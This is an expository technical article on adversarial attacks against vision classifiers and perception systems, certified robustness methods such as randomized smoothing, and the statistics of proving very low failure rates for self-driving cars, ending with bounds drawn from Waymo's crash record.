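Suppose a perception map estimates the lane offset as a weighted sum of one million pixel values, and the weights all have the same size but different signs. If every value moves up or down by one grey level at random, most of the effects cancel. The estimate typically shifts by only 1,000 times the effect of changing one value, 1,000 being the square root of a million. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one, so that no effects cancel and the estimate shifts by a million times the effect of changing one value. If the random changes shift the estimate by 0.2 millimetres, the attacker's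 changes shift it by 0.2 metres, which is the largest error the lane controller tolerates.

In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin apply the same argument to image classifiers. Although a neural network is not a weighted sum, the argument still applies approximately because smooth functions respond almost linearly to small changes. The attacker can find the right direction from the network's gradient, which takes about as much computation as a training step. Without access to the network, an attacker can estimate the gradient from repeated queries or use a substitute network, since a change that makes one network misclassify an image often works on others.

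The same effect has a geometric form. Let an image be a point in n dimensions, one for each pixel value, and let a flat boundary separate its class from another. The shortest push that changes the class has length r and points straight at the boundary. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so a random push typically moves the point towards the boundary by only about 1/√n of its length. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that a push drawn uniformly from a ball of radius L crosses the boundary with probability at most

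½ · (1 − r²/L²)^(n/2)

If L is ten times r, this probability is less than e^(−n/200). With 1,000 pixel values, at most about one random push in 300 crosses the boundary. With a million, the probability is below e^(−5000), which is a decimal point followed by more than 2,000 zeros. No practical number of random tests is likely to find such a push, even though a push a tenth as long would reach the boundary in the right direction.

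In high dimensions, typical points also lie close to a boundary. Bastounis and colleagues consider random points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where the northern hemisphere is one class and the southern hemisphere is the other. The squared coordinates of each point add up to 1, so each squared coordinate averages 1/n. By Markov's inequality, a point lies further than n^(−1/4) from the plane of the equator with probability at most 1/√n. In a million dimensions, at least 99.9 percent of points therefore lie within 0.032 of that plane, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. This effect is called concentration of measure. Moving almost any point a very short distance can change its class, even though the classifier is perfectly accurate.

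### Passing random tests and failing chosen ones

Sutton and colleagues combine these effects in a model with two classes. The points of each class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are 0.1 apart. In three dimensions, such balls would share more than 90 percent of their volume, but in 10,000 dimensions they share less than four millionths of it. The classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In 10,000 dimensions, their theorems give the following limits:

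- The classifier is wrong on at most about two points in a million.
- All but about two points in a million change class after some push of length 0.1.
- A random push of length 0.1 leads to a wrong class at most about three times in 100,000.

A zero-failure test would correctly certify this classifier at a very low ε, with or without random noise on the inputs, even though an attacker could fool the classifier on almost every input.

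They then tested neural networks on four sets of images. For each image, they used a gradient-based search to look for a small change that altered the class. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes, each no longer than a chosen multiple of the first change's length. An image failed the random test if any of the 2,000 altered its class.

| Test images | Values per image | Fail a chosen change | Of these, fail random changes up to 5 times as long | Of these, fail random changes up to 10 times as long |
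|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet (photographs), ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94% | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97% | not tested | 1.4% |

Random pushes were much less effective on the large images, as the theory predicts, but they succeeded far more often than they would if the boundary were flat. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives each push a probability of success of about one in ten million, so 2,000 pushes should have changed the class of about one image in 5,000. They changed the class of 41 percent. The boundaries of real networks curve, and the search may not have found the shortest possible push. The figure of e^(−5000) therefore describes flat boundaries and is not an estimate for any particular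 network.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding random noise to the training images barely reduced the networks' vulnerability to deliberately chosen changes and made them much less accurate. Sutton and colleagues attribute this hidden vulnerability to the margin between typical images and the decision boundary. Even a small margin is enough to hide the weakness from random tests. If typical images lay almost on the boundary, random noise would expose the weakness, but the classifier would also be visibly unreliable.

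### Certifying one image with random noise

Random noise can protect a classifier if it becomes part of the classifier. Randomised smoothing replaces a network's answer for an image with the answer it gives most often for noisy copies of that image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a procedure for certifying a single image:

1. The engineer chooses a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, σ = 0.5 is half the full range.
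2. The network classifies 100 noisy copies, and the engineer notes the most frequent class.
3. The network classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and the engineer counts how many fall in that class.
4. From this count, the engineer computes a number p. With confidence 1 − δ, a noisy copy falls in the class with probability at least p.
5. If p is above one half, the majority answer is the same for every change to the image shorter than R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, there is no certificate.

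The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels. A normally distributed value has probability p of being below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

Steps 2 to 4 are a PAC test of a fixed classifier, with noisy copies in place of cars, and step 5 turns the result into a guarantee that covers an attacker. A change of length r to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The network may have boundaries of any shape, but the proof identifies the worst one. Among all networks that put a fraction p of the original cloud in the class, the one that loses the most after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to it. Its share of the moved cloud is

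Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The samples only have to estimate p, and the formula covers every direction of attack. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible if p is all that the engineer knows about the network.

If all 100,000 copies agree and δ = 0.001, the zero-failure bound gives p = 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise R only to about 4.3σ. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, R is about 1.9. An attacker who spreads a change of this length evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image can alter each value by about 1.25 of 255 grey levels. The attacker could instead switch three values from their minimum to their maximum and leave the rest unchanged.

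Smoothing can detect a nearby boundary, even though short random pushes almost never cross one, because its noise is much longer. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 image has a total length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the certified radius. Noise of that length would cross a nearby flat boundary in a noticeable fraction of samples, and p would fall.

The certificate covers only the majority vote, so the original network, run on the image without noise, may still fail after a tiny change. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so an incorrect answer can have a large certified radius.

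Speed is another obstacle in a control loop. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Computing the majority answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was then too close to give an answer for 12 percent of the images. An attacker can push the vote towards a tie with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius, which would leave a car's controller without a measurement.

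*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have also applied smoothing to reinforcement-learning policies and neural controllers. A lane controller needs a number instead of a class, and the guarantee for numbers is weaker. Cohen and colleagues mention that if h is any output between 0 and 1, averaged over the noise, a change of length r to the image changes Φ⁻¹(h) by at most r/σ. If h represents a lane offset from −1 to 1 metres, a shift of 0.2 metres from the centre moves h from 0.5 to 0.6. The result rules out a larger shift only if the change to the image is shorter than about 0.25σ. With σ = 0.5, that is less than a tenth of a grey level per value in the 224-by-224 image, even if the average over the noise is known exactly.

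### Noise and image size

Many studies of attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. A common limit is 8 grey levels. If every value in a 224-by-224 colour image changes by 8 levels, the change has a length of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 copies would take noise with a standard deviation σ of 3.2 times the full range from black to white. For a 1920-by-1080 colour image, σ would be about 20 times that range. No class is likely to remain recognisable under so much noise.

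Other kinds of noise do not avoid the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that the variance of any noise that certifies a fixed change per value for every possible network must grow in proportion to the number of values. Certifying a length with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √n is therefore almost optimal. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also concludes that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best possible dependence on dimension. These limits apply to methods that treat the network as a black box. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit, but notes that using more information about the network than its success rate under noise could give better certificates.

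Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about resolution. If a sharper camera replaces each pixel with four that show nearly the same thing, averaging those four pixels cuts the noise in half, so the image stays recognisable at twice the σ. The certified length then doubles, so the permitted change per value stays the same. This works only if the extra pixels repeat information, whereas reading a distant sign requires the fine detail that the noise destroys.

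Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, find that even the upper limit on the certified length falls in proportion to 1/√n. They split each image into two smaller ones and smooth each one separately. With two equal halves, the rate they prove is about 2.8 times as large, but it still falls as images grow.

### Certified accuracy

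Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, because a proof may fail on a robust image, and at most the accuracy under known attacks, because a stronger attack may exist (*LiST*, 2026).

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at R = 0.5, 37 percent at R = 1 and 12 percent at R = 3. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier with the best result at R = 0.5 labelled 67 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the best one at R = 3 labelled 44 percent correctly.

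More recent methods remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before the network classifies the copy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this combination as state of the art. It works less well at large radii, where the diffusion model misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 values per image, this raised certified accuracy at R = 1.25 from 89.8 to 92.0 percent. A change of that size, spread evenly over such a small image, shifts each value by about 11 grey levels.

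Some networks can be certified without random sampling because they have a built-in limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how fast their output can change. If the scores of the top two classes are far enough apart, this limit proves, with no confidence parameter, that no small change to the input can reverse their order. The usual criticism of these networks has been that they perform poorly on large image sets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled the design to more than a billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier Lipschitz networks by 8 percent at R = 1 and by 3 percent at R = 0.14.

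More training images also help, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, reports that doubling the training set adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy under known attacks on the same images, without a certificate, is 74 percent, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. According to a fitted trend, reaching the expected ceiling of about 90 percent would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

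Certified accuracy is an average over test images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies 250 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. With so few images, chance typically shifts a result near 50 percent by about three percentage points. The certificate for an individual image does not depend on this average, but a car would need a certificate for every new camera frame.

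### From single images to a whole distribution

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses random samples to assess in advance how many future images will resist an attack. For each sampled image, the method records the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest change that alters the class, as measured by a separate local test. For each confidence level κ, it then reports the smallest distance ρ among all samples with at least that confidence.

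The required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, because each image is reduced to a point with two coordinates, confidence and distance. For each pair (κ, ρ), the counterexamples are the points with confidence of at least κ and distance below ρ, which form a corner-shaped region. This family of regions has VC dimension 2, like the intervals in the lane design. With confidence 1 − δ, a large enough sample therefore contains a point in every region of probability ε or more, so any region without a sample point has probability below ε.

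Among images with confidence of at least κ, the share with a distance below ρ is then less than ε/p_min, where p_min is a lower limit on how often such confidence occurs. For ε = 0.0001 and p_min = δ = 0.01, this share is below one percent, and the method needs 989,534 images. A zero-failure test of a single pair (κ, ρ) would need about 50,000. The method needs more images because its guarantee holds for all pairs at once, so the engineer can choose the thresholds after seeing the data.

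The result depends on how accurate the local test is. For networks with up to 9.5 million weights, Blohm and colleagues used a gradient-based attack as the test. If the attack misses a nearer change, the recorded distance is too large. The guarantee then describes how the network withstands that attack, and a stronger attack could break the guarantee. They also used a formal method that never overstates the distance, but only for networks that classify handwritten digits. For the larger of these, with 1.7 million weights, one run on 31,635 images took about four hours.

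The guarantee held on test images in 211 of 230 trials. Some of the 19 failures may have occurred because Blohm and colleagues obtained their samples by adding noise to a limited set of validation images. Their formula for distribution shift requires the sampled and real distributions to be very close. If the two differ by a total variation distance ρ_s, the bound becomes (ε + ρ_s)/(p_min − ρ_s). With the values above, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound from 1 to 12 percent, and a distance of 0.005 makes it vacuous.

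The method assumes that the original image is drawn at random and that the attacker can only alter it slightly. The guarantee still allows some images in which a slight alteration causes an error. An attacker who can also choose the scene, for example by waiting at a particular junction, can look for one of these images.

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a named attack instead. The engineer fixes the attack, the permitted size of the change to each image, and a finite list of attack settings, such as the number of search steps. A model counts as safe if, under every setting, the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one for at most a fraction α of images. For each setting, the procedure runs the attack on held-out images and calculates a p-value, which measures how likely an unsafe model would be to do as well by luck. It certifies the model only if the largest p-value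 is at most ζ, which corresponds to δ.

The engineer can use the full ζ for each setting, because the model must pass under all of them. An unsafe model is unsafe under at least one setting, where its chance of passing is at most ζ, so its chance of passing all of them is also at most ζ. Testing every setting would be slow, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to search for the most harmful one. Their theorem uses a stricter threshold to allow for possible error in the search.

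The test covered nine ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images, with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. At those values, a model passes if the worst setting fools it on no more than about 80 images. Larger models were safer than smaller ones of the same type, and attacks with access to the network's weights did more damage than attacks without it, even when they changed the images less. The certificate does not cover a larger change, a setting missing from the list, or a different attack, including one invented after the test.

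### The least noise that makes a control loop unsafe

In a closed loop, an attacker can choose a whole sequence of errors. A single error would have to exceed two metres to push the lane car with a = 1.4 from the centre past its one-metre limit, but 15 errors of 0.252 metres in a row are enough if they all point the same way. If each error pointed left or right at random, all 15 would agree in only one of 16,384 runs on average. A zero-failure test with 1,375 such runs would pass about 92 percent of the time.

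For neural controllers that choose from a short list of actions, a tree search can find the smallest sensor error that leads to an unsafe state. Each node of the tree is a state and each branch is an action. At each node, a verification program computes the smallest error that would make the network choose each action. The search always extends the path whose largest error so far is smallest, so the first unsafe path it completes is the one that needs the least error. Smaller errors cannot make the system unsafe from the same starting state within the number of steps searched.

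In tests on four simulated systems, the search found that small sensor errors can cause a controller to fail. For networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, errors of 0.63 percent of each sensor's range could lead to a crash. For a controller balancing a pole on a cart over 15 steps, the smallest noise found to cause failure was 1.6 percent. Two earlier attack methods succeeded on the same task only with noise above 10 percent, so a test that relied on them would have overstated the controller's tolerance about sixfold. A third method, which trains a network to attack the controller, needed noise of at least 1.65 percent.

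None of the unsafe paths resulted from an error at a single step. In both aircraft tasks, most of them needed errors in more than three quarters of the steps.

The guarantee applies to one starting state at a time, so covering a range of them again relies on sampling. The number of paths can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. The four controllers took only a few numbers as input, such as positions and angles. With a camera, the verification program would have to handle millions of pixel values at every node.

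In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues start with a limit on how much an attacker can alter the image. From that limit, they compute the range of state estimates the perception network could produce and then every state the plant could reach. Their method assumes that the network makes no error on unaltered images. They also pose the reverse problem of finding the largest change to the sensor data that the control loop can tolerate. This is generally hard because a limit on the state estimate does not translate directly into a limit on the image. As a basic method, they suggest searching for the image limit by bisection.

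### Attacks that no small radius covers

These certificates cover changes to the sensor's data up to a certain size, but a physical attacker changes the scene. Bastounis and colleagues mention printed stickers the size of a coin and sheets of paper attached to clothing, and Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration that a specially designed patch on the road could make vehicles leave their lane. Such objects can be visible, because they only have to mislead software that no person is checking at that moment.

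Suppose a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 colour image and changes each of the 7,500 values by half the range from black to white. The change has a length of 43, more than 20 times the certified radius of 1.9, although the sticker covers only five percent of the image. Projected light can change a larger area by a smaller amount. If it brightens a quarter of the image by 20 grey levels, the length is about 15, or eight times the radius.

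False lidar returns fit the certificates even less well. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected light, so a false return can make an empty road appear to contain an obstacle. If a beam should measure 50 metres but measures 5, the error is 45 metres, and a certificate that allows a few centimetres per beam does not apply. Many lidar systems produce a list of points instead of a fixed number of distances. A false return then adds a point, so the list is longer than the correct one, and a norm that compares them value by value is undefined.

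The certified region also contains many changes that an attacker outside the car could hardly produce, such as adjusting each of 150,528 values separately by one grey level. An engineer could instead describe the attack with physical quantities, such as a sticker's size, position and colours, but would then need a model of how each sticker looks to the camera from every angle.

A sticker on the road also stays in view for many frames, so the errors it causes can all be in the same direction, as in the 15-step attack on the lane car.

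## Proving very small failure rates

Even without an attacker, a road vehicle needs a far lower failure probability than the one percent in most of the examples so far. In the United States, a human driver has a fatal accident about once in a million hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that society will expect machines to be about a thousand times safer. That means at most one fatal accident in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

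### Three billion hours without a failure

The zero-failure bound also applies to rates. If failures occur independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per hour, a failure-free test must last T hours, where

T ≥ ln(1/δ) / λ

At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about three billion failure-free hours. One car would have to drive day and night for 342,000 years, or a million cars for 125 days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 4.7 billion hours.

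Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate the required driving at about 30 billion miles, or a billion hours at 30 miles per hour. A car with an accident rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would cover that distance without an accident 37 percent of the time, so showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower takes 90 billion accident-free miles. They add that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting the test again.

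Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails once every 10¹⁰ hours on average, so even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

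Engineers who repair software as they test it can extrapolate from its improvement to estimate how many more repairs it needs, but finding the remaining bugs could take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs per second would take about 340,000 years.

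### The miles needed to match human drivers

Matching human drivers is a more modest target. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, start from the American rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three different claims with 95 percent confidence:

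| Claim | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20 percent of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only five percent safer than human drivers, detecting this from deaths would take 215 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover even the 275 million miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time, and it has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

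Testing the perception map separately is no easier, because people have to label the images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images it would take to show that perception errors cause sufficiently few deaths on German roads. Under the paper's most favourable assumptions, which include a target ten times safer than human driving, the estimate is 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

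### Which sensing errors matter

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, respond by changing both the definition of a sensing error and the way engineers test for one. In their definition, an estimate is correct if it leads to an action nearly as good as the right one. Let s be the true state of the car and the traffic around it, and ŝ the estimate that the sensing system produces. Q(s, a) scores how well the drive will go if the car takes action a in state s, and π(s) is the action with the highest score. The sensing system is probably approximately correct if

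Pr{ Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − η } ≥ 1 − ε

where η is the largest acceptable loss of quality and ε is the failure probability. The paper itself writes ε for the loss and δ for the failure probability. An engineer can set several such requirements at once, for example by allowing mild mistakes fairly often and gross ones very rarely.

The definition excludes errors that do not affect the drive, such as misreading a traffic light for a lane the car is not using. It includes errors that are small in metres but change what the car must do. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and another car has stopped 150 metres ahead. If the stopped car is in the same lane, the moving car must brake at no less than 3 metres per second squared. If it is on the roadside, strong braking is unnecessary. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, or 3.3 percent of the distance, yet they require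 different actions. An error of 5 metres along the road would hardly matter, since it changes the required braking only from 3.0 to 3.1 metres per second squared.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position in lane widths and distance along the lane as a relative error. If Q changes by at most L for each unit of this error, an error of D can make the chosen action at most 2·L·D worse than the best one. The factor of two is needed because the error can raise the score of the chosen action and lower the score of the best one. Their lemma omits this factor, so it allows twice as much error as it should.

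The probability depends on a distribution of driving situations, which they propose to record from human drivers. The sensing system can then be retested offline after every update. They acknowledge that the self-driving car's own actions affect what it sees, but they consider this effect minor for any reasonable driving policy and think it can be corrected by altering the recorded data. Even a minor effect could matter for failure rates near 10⁻⁹, because a small change in how often the car meets a rare situation can dominate the result.

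They use this definition mainly for ride comfort. For safety, they prove that a set of driving rules keeps the car from causing accidents. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) sets out the logic of these rules. The rules take the current positions and speeds of the vehicles as given, so the car also needs sensors that almost never make a dangerous mistake.

### How voting reduces the testing

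A sensing system can miss a real danger, or it can report a danger that does not exist and make the car brake hard for no reason. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether the situation is dangerous. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Let p be an upper limit on the probability that any one subsystem misses a danger in an hour, and suppose that for every pair

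Pr(both miss) ≤ c·p²

The factor c describes how strongly the failures depend on each other, and is 1 if they are independent. Since there are three pairs, the union bound limits the probability that the vote misses a danger to 3cp². The same argument gives 3cp² for false alarms, so the probability of either mistake is at most

6·c·p²

With c = 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake of each kind in 77,000 hours, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ test examples can replace 10⁹. For 95 percent confidence in all six error rates together, the zero-failure bound requires about 370,000 hours. That is about 8,000 times fewer than three billion hours, and all three subsystems can use the same recorded drives.

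### Whether the subsystems fail independently

This saving depends on c. If the subsystems always fail together, two of them fail with probability p instead of p². Then c equals 1/p, the bound becomes 6p, and the vote is no safer than a single subsystem.

Measuring c directly would take more testing than the argument saves. The argument requires each kind of joint failure to have a probability of at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Showing this for one pair takes 18 billion hours without a joint failure, six times as long as testing the complete voting system. The 370,000 hours of subsystem tests provide almost no information about c. If no failure occurs in them, they show only that c is at most about 48,000, and c would be 77,000 if the subsystems always failed together.

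Butler and Finelli had raised this objection against redundant software, where separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote chooses among their outputs. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that they are independent. Experiments can therefore disprove independence when joint failures are common, but they cannot confirm it at the very low failure rates required here.

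Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99 percent confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

Neural networks show the same pattern. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights, and the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently. The combined system still fell well short of what independent networks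 would achieve.

These classifiers worked on small images and failed far more often than a car's sensors should, so the figure of 0.60 may not apply to rare failures. But the voting argument works only if the correlation is very low. With p at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, a correlation of 0.000013 doubles the probability of a joint failure.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake harmless metal objects for obstacles, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that are not there, and the vote counts these mistakes separately. They also expect the car to slow down in fog, which makes needless braking less dangerous. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends keeping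 the cameras separate from the radar and lidar, so that each group can drive the car without the other. Combining all the data in one channel would provide redundancy but not independence.

Some dependence between subsystems is tolerable. Suppose that heavy fog occurs in one percent of driving hours, that all failures happen in fog, and that the subsystems fail independently given fog. Each subsystem then fails in fog at 100 times its average rate. Two fail together with probability 0.01·(100p)², or 100p², so c is 100. The permitted p falls by a factor of √c, or 10, which raises the test requirement tenfold to 3.7 million hours.

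A fault that affects every sensor at once is much worse. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the measured positions while each sensor appears to work normally. If one such fault disabled all three subsystems once in ten million hours, it would add 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a hundred times the entire target. A test of 3.7 million hours would miss it about 70 percent of the time. Using several physically different sensors and cross-checking them is a useful practical defence, but it does not provide a value for c.

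### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with accelerated tests and simulation. One way to accelerate a test is importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in use and gives each one less weight. If p(x) is the probability density of case x in use and q(x) is its density in the test, a failure in case x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

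In the lane example, *a* follows a bell curve centred on 1.1 and exceeds the stability limit of 1.5 with a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating this probability with a standard error of ten percent takes about 3.2 million ordinary draws. If the engineer instead draws *a* from a bell curve centred on 1.5, half of the sampled cars are unstable, and about 450 draws are enough.

The method assumes that the engineer knows p(x) and roughly where the failures are. Suppose a software fault also makes every car with *a* below 0.7 fail. This doubles the true failure probability, but the shifted curve produces such a car only about once in 10¹⁵ draws. The 450 tests would give the same estimate as before, with the same apparent precision. For a camera, p(x) would have to be a distribution over road scenes, and few engineers could say in advance which scenes the perception map will misread.

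Other rare-event methods break a very unlikely failure into a chain of more likely steps. Splitting, for example, runs many simulated drives and keeps those in which the gap to another car falls below some limit. It restarts copies of these drives from that moment, keeps those in which the gap shrinks further, and repeats until some end in a collision. If one drive in ten is kept at each of nine stages, the collision probability is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error is at best 28 percent of the estimate. Direct simulation would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision.

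Splitting works if failures develop gradually and the engineer has a measure of how close each drive is to failing. A perception map that suddenly fails to detect a lorry gives no warning. Both methods also usually depend on a simulator, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. A simulator might predict one driving policy's accident rate to within 10⁻⁹ but be less accurate for a new policy. The new policy might, with probability 10⁻⁸, make an odd movement that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their reaction.

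Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the testing by adding prior evidence, for example from design reviews or earlier versions of the system. The engineer does not have to specify a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, only a statement such as "with probability θ, the rate is at most λ₀". The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is at most a higher value λ₁, the engineer needs

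T ≥ ln(19·(1 − θ)/θ) / (λ₁ − λ₀)

failure-free hours, where 19 is the odds ratio for 95 percent. If θ is 0.9, λ₀ is 10⁻¹⁰ and λ₁ is 10⁻⁹, this comes to 830 million hours instead of three billion. If θ is only 0.5, it is 3.3 billion, and the prior evidence saves nothing. An engineer whose prior statement is about 10⁻⁹ itself gains no confidence from any amount of failure-free driving, because the true rate could lie just above that value. The method therefore assumes that the engineer can justify strong confidence in an even lower rate before the test begins.

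Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed proposals for reducing road testing of driver assistance and automated driving. They found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests.

### What Waymo's record can bound

The largest relevant record comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

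| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for those that nobody reported to the police.

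The record is long enough to bound all three rates well below the human ones. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes and three with a serious injury or death. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, then with 95 percent confidence the true rates per million miles are at most 0.76 for injury crashes and 0.029 for crashes with a serious injury or death. The limit for the latter is about a seventh of the human rate, even though it is based on only three crashes.

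Deaths are too rare to support the same conclusion. Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Even if none had occurred, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. That rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes motorways and rural roads.

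A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is much harder to prove. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours. Even with no failures, that much driving would support a bound of only about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times the target.

These bounds also describe an average over many versions of the software. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles between them would make each estimate less certain. Suppose a new release has driven ten million miles, which would take a few weeks at Waymo's current rate of millions of miles per week. With seven injury crashes, the upper bound on its injury-crash rate would be 1.3 per million miles, well below the human rate. But even with no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.30 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. A few weeks of driving can therefore show whether a release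 causes many more injuries, but not whether it raises the rate of serious crashes.

The bounds also apply only to the mix of roads and weather in the record. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see it as a limitation that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo leaves motorways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. None of its five areas gets much snow.

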